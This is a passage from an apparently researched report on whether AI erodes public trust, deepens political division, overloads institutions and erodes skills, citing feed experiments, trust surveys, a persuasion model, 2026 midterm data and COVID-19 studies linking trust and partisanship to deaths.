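The first large experiments on this found little effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of ranked by an algorithm. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms but were no less polarised, the researchers reported in 2023. In a related experiment, they cut the share of content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on polarisation.

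However, a chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, directly changed how much hostility people saw. They used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms, then moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the same kind of scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

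Between 1978 and 2020 the gap between the parties grew by about 0.7 points a year, so a 2-point change equals roughly three years of growth. That is a lot for ten days, but another ten days might not add another 2 points, and the change might not last once the feeds returned to normal. Meta's experiments ran for much longer but did not target hostile posts. A company could use the technique from the ten-day experiment to make its feed less divisive, although it might lose money if users then spent less time there.

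It is less clear whether chatbots divide people. Lin and colleagues' chatbots influenced a candidate's opponents more than supporters, so if both parties used equally good ones, their voters might move closer together. But the petition experiments suggest that a chatbot could intensify a conflict without changing anyone's mind if it mainly makes supporters more active.

### Why cheap persuasion might keep a society divided

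So far, any division has been a side effect of attempts to win votes or hold attention. In *Polarization by Design*, the economist Kunievsky (2025) asks when a powerful group, which he calls an elite, would divide the public on purpose. An elite could be a ruling party or a company that can afford to influence opinion on a large scale.

His model has a simple structure:

1. In each period, society chooses between two policies by majority vote.
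2. The elite wants whichever policy suits the circumstances, and these may change from one period to the next.
3. It can pay to move public opinion in either direction. Large moves cost disproportionately more than small ones.
4. Opinion stays where the elite leaves it until the elite pays to move it again.

An elite in this position benefits from keeping opinion close to an even split, because it can then shift the majority with little effort whenever its needs change. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull".

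An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 80 per cent of the public supports strict limits on AI. The elite also wants the limits today, but has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to remove them next year. The cost of moving opinion is the square of the number of points moved, so 10 points cost 100 units and 30 points cost 900.

If the elite waits, it has a 50 per cent chance of having to move opinion by 30 points, so its expected cost is 450. If it instead moves support from 80 to 70 per cent this year, the cost is 100 now plus a 50 per cent chance of 400 later, for an expected total of 300. The limits stay in place this year either way. The elite therefore lowers its expected cost by weakening support for a policy it currently favours.

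Suppose the elite values getting its way next year at 500 units. It has only a 50 per cent chance of needing to change the majority, so the plan is worth 250 on average. If the plan costs 300, the elite will leave opinion alone. If AI halves the cost of persuasion, the plan costs 150 and becomes worthwhile, so in the model cheaper persuasion leads to a more divided public.

The result relies heavily on the assumption that opinions don't drift back after the elite shifts them. In the 2026 contest with debaters, only about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If opinion drifts back that quickly, the elite gains little by shifting it a year in advance and would do better to wait until it needs a new majority. Repeated persuasion might hold opinion in place, but the elite would have to keep paying for it.

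The elite must also be uncertain about what it will want. If it knew it would always want strict limits on AI, it would have no reason to weaken a majority that favours them. Some AI companies may well be uncertain in this way. A company could oppose regulation while trying to catch up with its competitors and favour regulation once it is ahead.

Competition between elites can reverse the result. When two elites with opposing aims take turns in power, each knows that its rival could easily win over an evenly divided public. Both therefore have a reason to build majorities that are hard to overturn, and easier persuasion can then increase or reduce polarisation. The argument that elites would deliberately divide the public is thus strongest where one group dominates the means of persuasion, as a government that controlled its country's chatbots would.

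In the model, "polarisation" also has a narrower meaning than in the feed experiments: how evenly the public is split on a policy. People can be evenly split without disliking each other. An even split could still obstruct decisions about advanced AI, since a small shift in opinion could overturn a law or an international agreement. But the model's results are no reason to expect the hostility that makes people reject a safety test because the other party cites it.

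## Has AI lowered trust and overloaded people and institutions?

Even without changing anyone's opinion on a political issue, AI could damage public knowledge by making people doubt trustworthy sources or by leaving officials and editors with more material than they have time to check. Pollsters have measured trust for decades, but the evidence on overload is patchier and comes mainly from institutions that counted what they received.

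### Most of the decline came before generative AI

In 1964, 77 per cent of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, according to *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025). The figure had fallen to 20 per cent by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and was 17 per cent in September 2025. So 57 points of the 60-point fall came before ChatGPT's release, and 41 of those came between 1964 and 1974, during the Vietnam War and Watergate.

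Trust in the news media followed a similar path. Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* reports that it fell from between 68 and 72 per cent in the 1970s to 34 per cent in 2022. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) reports a slight recovery after a record low in 2025.

| Who trusts whom | Earlier high | Last figure before ChatGPT | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, federal government | 77% (1964) | 20% (May 2022) | 17% (September 2025) |
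| Americans, mass media | 72% (1970s) | 34% (September 2022) | 33% (September 2026) |
| Americans, scientists | 87% (April 2020) | about 77% (December 2021) | 77% |
| People in OECD countries, national government | no earlier survey | 43.2% (2021) | 42.7% (2025) |

The figures for scientists come from Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, which also found that public confidence has not fallen since 2023 in any of the eight groups it covers. Trust between people also fell before today's AI. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share of people who said most others can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018.

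Even the changes since 2022 are hard to blame on AI, because trust moved in opposite directions among Democrats and Republicans. Between May 2024 and September 2025, Democrats' trust in the federal government fell from 35 to 9 per cent while Republicans' rose from 11 to 26 per cent. Both groups had access to the same chatbots, but the presidency had changed hands. Overall trust in the media stayed nearly level, but *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Democrats' trust fell from 70 per cent in 2022 to 50 per cent in 2026, while Republicans' rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the last year alone.

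Results also depend on how the question is worded. Three months before that recovery, Gallup asked a different question and found record-low confidence in television news and newspapers (Bannister, 2026, *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds*).

The sharpest recent fall in trust was in America's health agencies. About three-quarters of Americans trusted them in 2024, but only 60 to 62 per cent did in February 2026. However, the same survey found that many people still trusted the agencies' career scientists, and had more confidence in them than in the agencies' leaders. About two-thirds trusted the scientists, compared with about four in ten for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (SSRS, *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*, 2026).

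If AI strongly reduced trust, we would expect a decline across the many countries where people now use it. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) found a small dip in trust in national governments between 2021 and 2023, then a recovery. In spring 2026, 27 per cent of Americans asked the same question trusted the federal government, which would rank the United States 31st of 39 countries, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that trust in news had stayed at 40 per cent for three years across the countries surveyed.

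These trends don't rule out harm from AI either. Trust might have recovered further without it, as the pandemic receded and inflation slowed. Surveys can't measure what trust in the United States would have been without ChatGPT, so the question needs experiments.

### Does knowing about fakes make people doubt real evidence?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 Americans, on whether politicians benefit from dismissing true reports as fake. Participants saw reports of real scandals, each followed by an invented response from the politician involved. In some versions the politician called the report fake, either by saying that nobody can know what is true any more or by rallying supporters against the other side. Both kinds of denial won the politician more support than silence or an apology, including among voters of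 the opposing party.

The denials did not lower general trust in the media. They worked against written reports but largely failed when participants had watched a video of the scandal. A company might therefore be able to discredit a leaked safety memo but not leaked footage. However, the experiments took place before anyone could produce a convincing video by typing a sentence, and viewers who know this is possible may now find the same denial more believable. Repeating the video experiment today would show whether denials have become more effective against video.

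Viewers would have good reason to be unsure. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers, covering about 86,000 participants, and found that people classified real and fake items correctly 55.5 per cent of the time. The margin of error included 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

With accuracy that low, trying to spot fakes by eye can do more harm than believing everything. Suppose a person sees 1,000 videos, 20 of them fake, and correctly judges 55 per cent of the fakes and 55 per cent of the genuine videos. They will catch 11 fakes but also reject 441 genuine videos, so about 98 per cent of the videos they call fake will be genuine. Outside a laboratory, people can also ask who published a video and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

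Warnings can push people towards this kind of mistake. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings didn't make participants better at identifying manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to call any video fake, including real ones. Hoes and colleagues found that common remedies for misinformation, such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

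*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) reports a field experiment in which some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tried to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Afterwards, these readers said they trusted the news less, including the newspaper itself. But they visited its website 2.5 per cent more often over the following days and were more likely to be subscribers five months later, probably because a reputable source becomes more useful when people can't judge a picture for themselves. A survey of trust alone would have missed this benefit. However, the participants already read a serious newspaper, and people without that habit might give up on news instead.

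How much reason people have to doubt what they see depends on what is circulating. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. According to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, 94 created a substantially false impression. Of the 112, 46 could have contributed to a specific harm, such as financial loss, damage to health or vigilante violence, and the other 66 had little or no potential to do so.

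The charity also says that more people in Britain see AI misinformation than ever before. That may well be true, but a collection of examples cannot establish it. The researchers did not compare the 112 items with misinformation made without AI, which could have been just as harmful, and they assessed possible harm instead of measuring actual harm. The study is more useful for showing where harm might occur. Most of the possible harms it identified were to society broadly, such as social unrest or changed political attitudes.

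### Cheap to write, costly to check

Writing to a government agency, appealing a decision or requesting public records takes effort. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* describes this effort as an implicit filter that keeps submissions to a number staff can read. AI removes nearly all the effort of writing, but staff still have to check facts, identify the sender and decide what to do.

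Agencies were vulnerable to mass submissions before generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them. After the 2020 election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections. AI makes such floods easier to produce, and harder to recognise because each submission can be worded differently.

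Software maintainers have some of the clearest measurements of overload. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, and he used to pay people who reported security flaws. As AI-written reports multiplied in 2025, the share of reports that described a real flaw fell from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one flaw, compared with about seven before, and Stenberg stopped the payments in January 2026. But in 2025 a researcher also used AI tools to analyse curl's code and sent Stenberg a list of problems that led to about 50 fixes.

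The effort that went into a text also used to be a sign of its quality. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million scientific preprints. Researchers who appeared to have adopted AI then posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. Sophisticated prose was associated with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. An editor who relied on good writing to decide what to read first would now often choose badly.

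Courts face the same problem with legal citations, which a judge or opposing lawyer has to look up. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 cases worldwide in which someone submitted material that AI had invented. Somebody caught the invented material in each of these cases, so they show both that checking works and how much of it courts now have to do.

Institutions can use AI to filter what they receive, but filters miss some AI text and remove some human writing. Suppose an agency can read 3,000 comments on a draft AI rule and receives 20,000, of which people wrote 2,000 and AI wrote the rest. A filter that removes 95 per cent of the AI comments and 10 per cent of the human ones leaves 2,700, few enough to read, but it also discards 200 comments that people wrote. A stricter filter would discard more human comments, and a looser one could leave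 more comments than the agency can read. Even a filter that identified AI text perfectly would reject a comment from someone who had a good argument and used AI to express it.

A few institutions have instead redesigned how they consult people. On some online platforms, participants vote on short statements, and the software highlights proposals that appeal to opposing groups, so sending more text achieves nothing. Randomly chosen citizen panels are even harder to flood, because people can't nominate themselves.

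Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that overload links today's harms to the larger dangers of advanced AI, because overloaded governments regulate AI badly and badly regulated AI overloads them further. He presents no measurements of this loop. The cases from software, science and the courts support his premise that AI increases the work of checking, but they do not show that regulators have become worse at judging AI. An agency could test this by tracking how long its staff take to evaluate safety reports and how many serious errors they miss.

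### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

Most of the worries so far concern false or low-quality material. Economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe how accurate AI could do damage, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). Their theory, as MIT summarises it, works as follows:

1. A good decision requires general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor needs to understand shares and bonds, and also how much risk they can personally bear.
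2. People usually acquire both together. A programmer who diagnoses a rare bug fixes their own system and may post the solution on a public forum.
3. The programmer gets most of the benefit from the fix, whereas other people get most of the benefit from the post. People therefore contribute less to shared knowledge than would be best for everyone.
4. Shared knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so someone has to keep renewing it.
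5. An AI system that gives each person good advice about their own situation removes much of their reason to learn. They contribute less, and shared knowledge declines.
6. Learning about one's own situation is less worthwhile when there is less shared knowledge to combine it with. Below a critical level, learning and shared knowledge drag each other down.

At the end of this process the personal advice is useless too, because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

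More accurate AI advice can leave a society with less shared knowledge, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the stock of shared knowledge loses a tenth of its value each year, and people without AI add 8 points a year by learning. The stock settles at 80 points, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. With fairly accurate AI, people learn less and add 6 points, so the stock settles at 60. With very accurate AI, they add only 4, so the stock falls below 50. At that point people almost stop learning and add only 1 point a year, and the stock falls towards 10.

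Several things can prevent collapse. If better forums and search tools doubled the value of what each person contributed, the society with very accurate AI would add 8 points a year again and stay at 80. Compulsory training, as in medicine, also keeps people learning whether or not they need to. AI could add to shared knowledge by making discoveries, although in the model this has to happen on a large scale to stop the decline. The economists propose a more drastic remedy, which is to ban such AI until knowledge recovers and then permanently limit its accuracy. In the example, a society that had fallen to 30 points would need about five years of the ban to get back above 50.

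Limiting accuracy would give up definite benefits now to avoid a collapse that may never happen. It would also be hard to enforce, since users and companies would want the more accurate product.

There is some evidence that good advice from AI leads people to share less knowledge with one another. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25 per cent relative to similar forums in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT. The comparison makes AI a likely cause. But the drop in posts does not prove that programmers as a group know less, and nobody has observed the later downward spiral.

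In the example, shared knowledge takes about 13 years to fall from 80 points to the critical level. If the real decline is that slow, it would probably come too late to affect the largest decisions about advanced AI.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Cognitive offloading could work faster, because a single official can get out of practice in months. Much of the evidence is correlational. Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain for *AI Tools in Society* (2025) and found that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 professionals who used AI at work, who reported thinking less critically about its output if they had more confidence in AI, and more critically if they had more confidence in themselves. Either pattern could arise because people who dislike effortful thinking choose to rely on AI.

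Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) by running an experiment on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than those with only their books. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than the books-only group. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better than the books-only group in practice and about the same in the exam. So AI can stop people learning a skill, but better design can largely prevent this.

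For decisions about advanced AI, it matters more whether experts lose skills they already have. A study of experienced doctors in Poland suggests that they might. Before their clinics introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopies, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4 per cent. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed to the drop.

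Using AI is also different from deferring to it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought. They point out that most studies record people's reported behavior or intentions, and that hardly any examine how repeated delegation affects a person's judgment over time. Human approval offers little protection if the person has no time to question what they are approving. A regulator who must sign off on 200 AI-written summaries in an eight-hour day has about two and a half minutes for each.

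The same tools could also improve people's skills. Marchal, Chan and colleagues warn of deskilling but expect AI to make specialised knowledge more accessible and tailor teaching to each learner (*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, 2026). A congressional aide who could not understand a safety test alone might understand it with AI's help, without losing any skill.

### The 2026 midterms

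Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the US midterm elections, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Groups affiliated with the Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the adverts. Spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024, but this mostly reflects how little campaigns used AI then, since it implies a 2024 total of only about $62,000.

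By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. The adverts ranged from AI pictures in place of stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. More than 70 per cent of the videos did not disclose the use of AI, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Viewers therefore could not assume that an unlabelled video was real.

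Republicans bought most of these adverts and lost both houses of Congress, but we can't tell whether they would have done worse without them. The spending figures also don't show whether the adverts made voters doubt genuine footage. To find that out, researchers would need to show the same real videos to similar voters in places with many AI adverts and places with few, and ask whether they think the videos are genuine.

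Chatbots are easier to test because their answers about voting can be checked against official rules. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that, before the election, 21 per cent of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14 per cent of their October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 per cent.

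Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

If everyone in that 21 per cent had asked one question about how to vote, and chatbots had erred at the average rate, about 3 per cent of adults would have received a wrong answer. The true number was probably lower, since many people only wanted to know about candidates, and some would have seen the correct rules elsewhere. Still, someone given the wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote. The test shows that chatbots misinform some voters, but it does not show whether they leave voters worse informed overall, because it did not measure how often people get voting rules wrong when they use a search engine or ask a friend.

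## Did trust and political division affect how countries fared in the pandemic?

Low trust and political division matter to this report's question only if they make collective decisions worse. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured recent test of whether they do. Nearly every country faced the same virus within a few months, and researchers can compare infections and deaths with surveys of trust and records of how people voted.

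Trust and party loyalty are only rough proxies for how well people judge what is true, though, because a trusting person can be badly misinformed. Infections and deaths are also an imperfect measure of collective decisions. They depend both on what governments decided, sometimes wrongly, and on whether people complied. Most of the research on trust concerns compliance.

### Why preparedness scores did not predict results

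Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They could not simply use official counts, because many countries missed most of their infections. They used modelled estimates that correct for this, which ranged from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan. Their analysis had three stages:

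1. They estimated how far each country's infection rate depended on conditions that its government could not quickly change. These were the season, income per person, population density, the share of people living below 100 metres, and likely earlier exposure to related viruses (judged from the local species of bat). They then calculated the rate each country would have had if it had been average in all of these.
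2. They compared these standardised rates with 28 indicators, one at a time. The indicators covered preparedness, health care, government, inequality and trust.
3. They checked whether the indicators that mattered also went with higher vaccination or with people moving around less.

They did the same for the share of infected people who died, adjusting mainly for age. Age differences alone accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between countries.

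Two scores of pandemic preparedness, the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, had no meaningful association with countries' standardised infection or death rates. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on both but kept their infection and death rates low.

These scores mostly measure capacities, such as laboratories and systems for detecting outbreaks. Their designers meant them to help countries find gaps, not to predict which countries would do best. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores also miss the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. A country whose laboratories can identify a new virus within days may still be unable to persuade people to stay at home. Similarly, a country could have the world's best institute for testing AI models and still fail to act on its results.

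### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Three of the 28 indicators were significantly associated with infections. Countries with more trust in government, more trust between people, or less corruption had fewer infections. The table shows the results for trust.

| | Trust in government | Interpersonal trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in infection rates explained | 7.4% | 16.5% |
| Estimated reduction in global infections if every country had at least Denmark's level | 12.9% | 40.3% |
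| 95% interval for that reduction | 5.7 to 17.8% | 24.3 to 51.4% |

Bollyky and colleagues chose Denmark because it was at about the 75th percentile of the countries measured. Danish levels of interpersonal trust would have prevented about 174 of the world's 433 infections per 1,000 people over the period, and Danish levels of trust in government would have prevented about 56.

These estimates hold only if the association is causal, as Bollyky and colleagues say. The calculation assumes that a country that reached Denmark's level of trust would also have the lower infection rate that usually goes with it. The intervals allow for errors in the data and in fitting the model, but not for the possibility that trust has no effect. An interval of 24 to 51 per cent therefore does not mean that the true effect is almost certainly at least 24 per cent.

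Trust and low infection rates might both result from something else. In these data, low interpersonal trust was closely associated with income inequality and corruption. Inequality is an unlikely explanation because it was not significantly associated with infections. Corruption is more plausible because it was significantly associated with them, though less strongly than trust was.

Differences in corruption could make trust seem to prevent infections even if trust had no effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 low-corruption countries have 30 infections per 100 people and 20 high-corruption countries have 50, regardless of trust. If 16 of the low-corruption countries but only 4 of the high-corruption ones have high trust, the high-trust countries will average 34 infections per 100 people and the low-trust ones 46. Anyone who looked only at trust would conclude that it prevents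 about a quarter of infections. Bollyky and colleagues could not rule this out, because they compared infections with each indicator separately. They had little choice, as the indicators overlap heavily and many countries lack data on some of them.

How a country fared could also have affected trust. The surveys of trust date from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their government handled the virus. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 early papers and found that trust in government rose in many countries when the outbreak began. But Spaniards who had caught the virus, or whose friends or relatives had, trusted the authorities less. Bad outbreaks may therefore have lowered trust in some places.

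Bollyky and colleagues could not explain 60.6 per cent of the variation in infections between countries, even after allowing for the background conditions and both kinds of trust. That figure rests on the assumption that the two kinds of trust are independent. If people who trust their neighbours also tend to trust their government, the two explain some of the same variation and the unexplained share is larger.

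The results for vaccination make a causal effect more plausible. Among middle-income and rich countries with a reasonable supply of vaccine, those with more trust of either kind vaccinated more of their people. But trust and infections were already associated by October 2020, before any country had vaccinated its population. Corruption was the only one of the three indicators that was associated with how much people reduced their movements. So if trust prevented infections in the first ten months, we don't know how.

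Trust in science had no significant association with infections. This counts somewhat against the worry about AI, which is largely about whether people believe the right experts, because trust in science is the closest of the three measures to that. But the measure was crude. It was the share of people in a 2018 survey who said they trusted science "a lot", and people can trust science in general and still reject a particular health agency's advice.

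### The governor's party and the voters' party

Comparing regions within one country avoids some of these problems, because the regions share a national government and a vaccine supply. A useful case is the United States, which was rated the best prepared of 195 countries but then had some of the highest death rates in the world.

In *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (2023), Bollyky, Castro and colleagues compared the 50 states and Washington, DC, up to July 2022. They adjusted death rates for age and for conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. This raised Utah's rate from 219 to 467 deaths per 100,000 people, because its population is unusually young and healthy, and lowered West Virginia's from 575 to 322. Arizona's adjusted rate of 581 was still about four times Hawaii's 147.

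US states where a larger share of people voted for Donald Trump in 2020 had more infections and deaths. The governor's party did not predict a state's death rate. Five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted death rates had Republican governors, including Vermont, New Hampshire and Maryland, all of which voted for Joe Biden.

One explanation is that orders matter less than people's willingness to follow them. In states that voted for Biden, vaccination was higher where there were more doctors and fewer people without health insurance. In states that voted for Trump, neither factor made a detectable difference, except where people had more years of education. Access to health care apparently raised vaccination only where people were willing to use it.

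Governors' decisions may still have mattered, since states that imposed more restrictions had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that Oklahoma, which imposed the fewest, would have had 32 per cent fewer infections with California's policies, though the interval runs from 2 to 63 per cent. A governor's party is also a poor guide to policy if governors adapt to their voters. A Republican seeking re-election in Vermont, for example, has good reason to govern differently from one in Oklahoma.

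Some of the political gap may also reflect different priorities rather than different beliefs about the facts. States that kept more people in work tended to have more deaths, about 143 more per 100,000 people for each percentage point of employment they saved. A voter who understood the danger might still have wanted restaurants to stay open, and better information would not have settled that disagreement.

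Interpersonal trust also predicted lower death rates among the states. A state where 50 per cent of people trusted others had a death rate 12.9 per cent lower, on average, than one where 40 per cent did (interval 4.6 to 20.4 per cent). Trust in scientists was associated with fewer infections but not with fewer deaths.

Again, trust was hard to separate from other advantages. Equally unusual differences in poverty and in access to good health care were associated with 23.3 per cent more deaths where poverty was higher and 18.6 per cent fewer where access was better. States with little trust also tended to have more poverty, less education and worse health care. Bollyky and colleagues therefore advise treating these as "a package of traits" rather than as separate causes.

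Marziali, Hogg and colleagues (2024), in *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, tried to separate the effects of trust and political division by comparing 374 counties. They measured trust using surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic cannot have changed the answers. They adjusted for income, inequality, age, race, health insurance, population density and the Republican share of the vote.

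More trusting counties still had fewer deaths, but the difference was small. Counties where ten more people in every hundred trusted others had about 2.5 fewer deaths per 100,000 people by October 2021. The comparison of states implies nearly 50 fewer for the same difference in trust, though over a longer period. Counties with ten more Republican voters in every hundred had about 33 more deaths per 100,000, which is 13 times the difference associated with trust across counties.

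The county study may well underestimate the effect of trust. It had an average of only 29 survey responses per county, spread over 16 years, and random error in measuring trust usually makes its effect look smaller. But most of the apparent effect of trust among the states could also be due to the other characteristics that accompany it.

### Deaths among Republicans and Democrats

Comparisons of counties or states can't show which party's voters died. If a Republican county has many deaths, the dead could in principle all be Democrats. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, avoided this problem by matching death records to voter files in Florida and Ohio, the only two states whose older files they could readily obtain.

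Their data covered 538,159 people who died between 2018 and 2021, half of them aged 78 or over. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to predict how many Republicans and Democrats in each age group would have died in each county without the pandemic. Excess deaths are those above the predicted number. The gap in the last column is adjusted for differences in age and state.

| Period | Republicans' excess deaths | Democrats' excess deaths | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
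|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points (6.0 to 9.3) |

Before every adult could get a vaccine, Republicans and Democrats died at similar rates. Afterwards, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans. For every 1,000 deaths that would have happened anyway, there were about 258 additional deaths among Republicans and 181 among Democrats.

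The timing and geography of the gap suggest that it came from vaccination, which surveys show was less common among Republicans. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost disappeared in those with the highest. However, Wallace and colleagues did not know which individuals had been vaccinated. Republicans and Democrats may also have differed in health, income or insurance in ways that mattered more once the Delta variant arrived.

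The gap also varied by state and age. It came mainly from Ohio and was not statistically significant in Florida. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. If vaccination explains the gap, the difference in vaccination rates between the parties must have varied a good deal too.

An earlier version of the study, the working paper *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 153 per cent, more than three times the published figure. In both versions the gap appeared only after vaccines became available, so its timing is more certain than its size.

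County-level research seems to contradict even this. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that the virus first hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. But between October 2020 and February 2021, before most people could get a vaccine, death rates in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules were up to three times those in Democratic-leaning counties.

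Both findings could be right, because masks and distancing protect other people as well as the person who takes the precaution. In a county where few people wear masks, the virus spreads among Democrats and Republicans even if Democrats are more careful, so the whole county suffers but neither party fares much worse than the other. A vaccine mainly protects the person who has it, so we would expect a gap between neighbours from different parties to appear only after vaccines became available and some people refused them.

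There is good evidence that precautions differed by party. *The health costs of losing political representation*, which summarises this research, reports that data from 15 million smartphones showed people in Republican counties keeping less distance from others, and that these counties later had more infections and deaths. Another study found that party was the best predictor of whether someone wore a mask.

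The pattern also appeared in Brazil. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found that municipalities with more votes for Jair Bolsonaro, who played down the pandemic as president, had higher peaks of excess deaths. This study, too, compares places, so it does not show that Bolsonaro's own voters were more likely to die.

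### A gap that began before the pandemic

Differences in health between left and right existed before COVID-19, so the pandemic may not have caused all of the gap in deaths. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) uses data from a study that has followed Americans since they were at school in the 1990s. Interviewers took blood samples and measured blood pressure and weight, and the researchers later checked death records up to 2022.

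In 2008 and 2009, conservatives and liberals in this group were about equally healthy. By 2016 to 2018, the most conservative were the least healthy. About half of the growing difference came from people who changed sides, because those who became conservative were less healthy than those who became liberal. Another third came from people who stayed on the same side but whose health diverged.

Between 2020 and 2022, when most of the group were in their early forties, about 0.2 per cent of the "very liberal" died of disease. The rate among the "very conservative" was 1.14 percentage points higher, with an interval of 0.18 to 2.11. Causes other than COVID-19, such as heart disease and cancer, accounted for about 0.8 points of the gap, although that part alone is just short of statistical significance. The overall gap persisted when Elder and O'Brian compared people living in the same county,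 so local policies and hospitals can't fully explain it.

This makes the results from Florida and Ohio harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues adjusted for any difference in death rates that already existed in 2018 and 2019, but not for a difference that was still growing. If Republicans' health was getting worse for other reasons, some of their excess deaths would have occurred without the pandemic. But a slow decline would not explain why the gap opened so suddenly in the summer of 2021. The people in Elder and O'Brian's study were also about 35 years younger than most of those who died in Florida and Ohio.

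Elder and O'Brian suspect that distrust of medicine now affects far more than vaccination. In a 2024 survey of 21,751 Americans, they found that people on the right trusted their own doctors less and were less likely to follow their advice. Those with chronic illnesses were also more doubtful about their medicines. The differences were only about 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the survey took place after the pandemic deaths it might help explain. But if distrust of a disputed vaccine can spread to other medicines, such as blood pressure tablets, a discredited AI warning might also make people distrust later ones.

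### When trust makes people less careful

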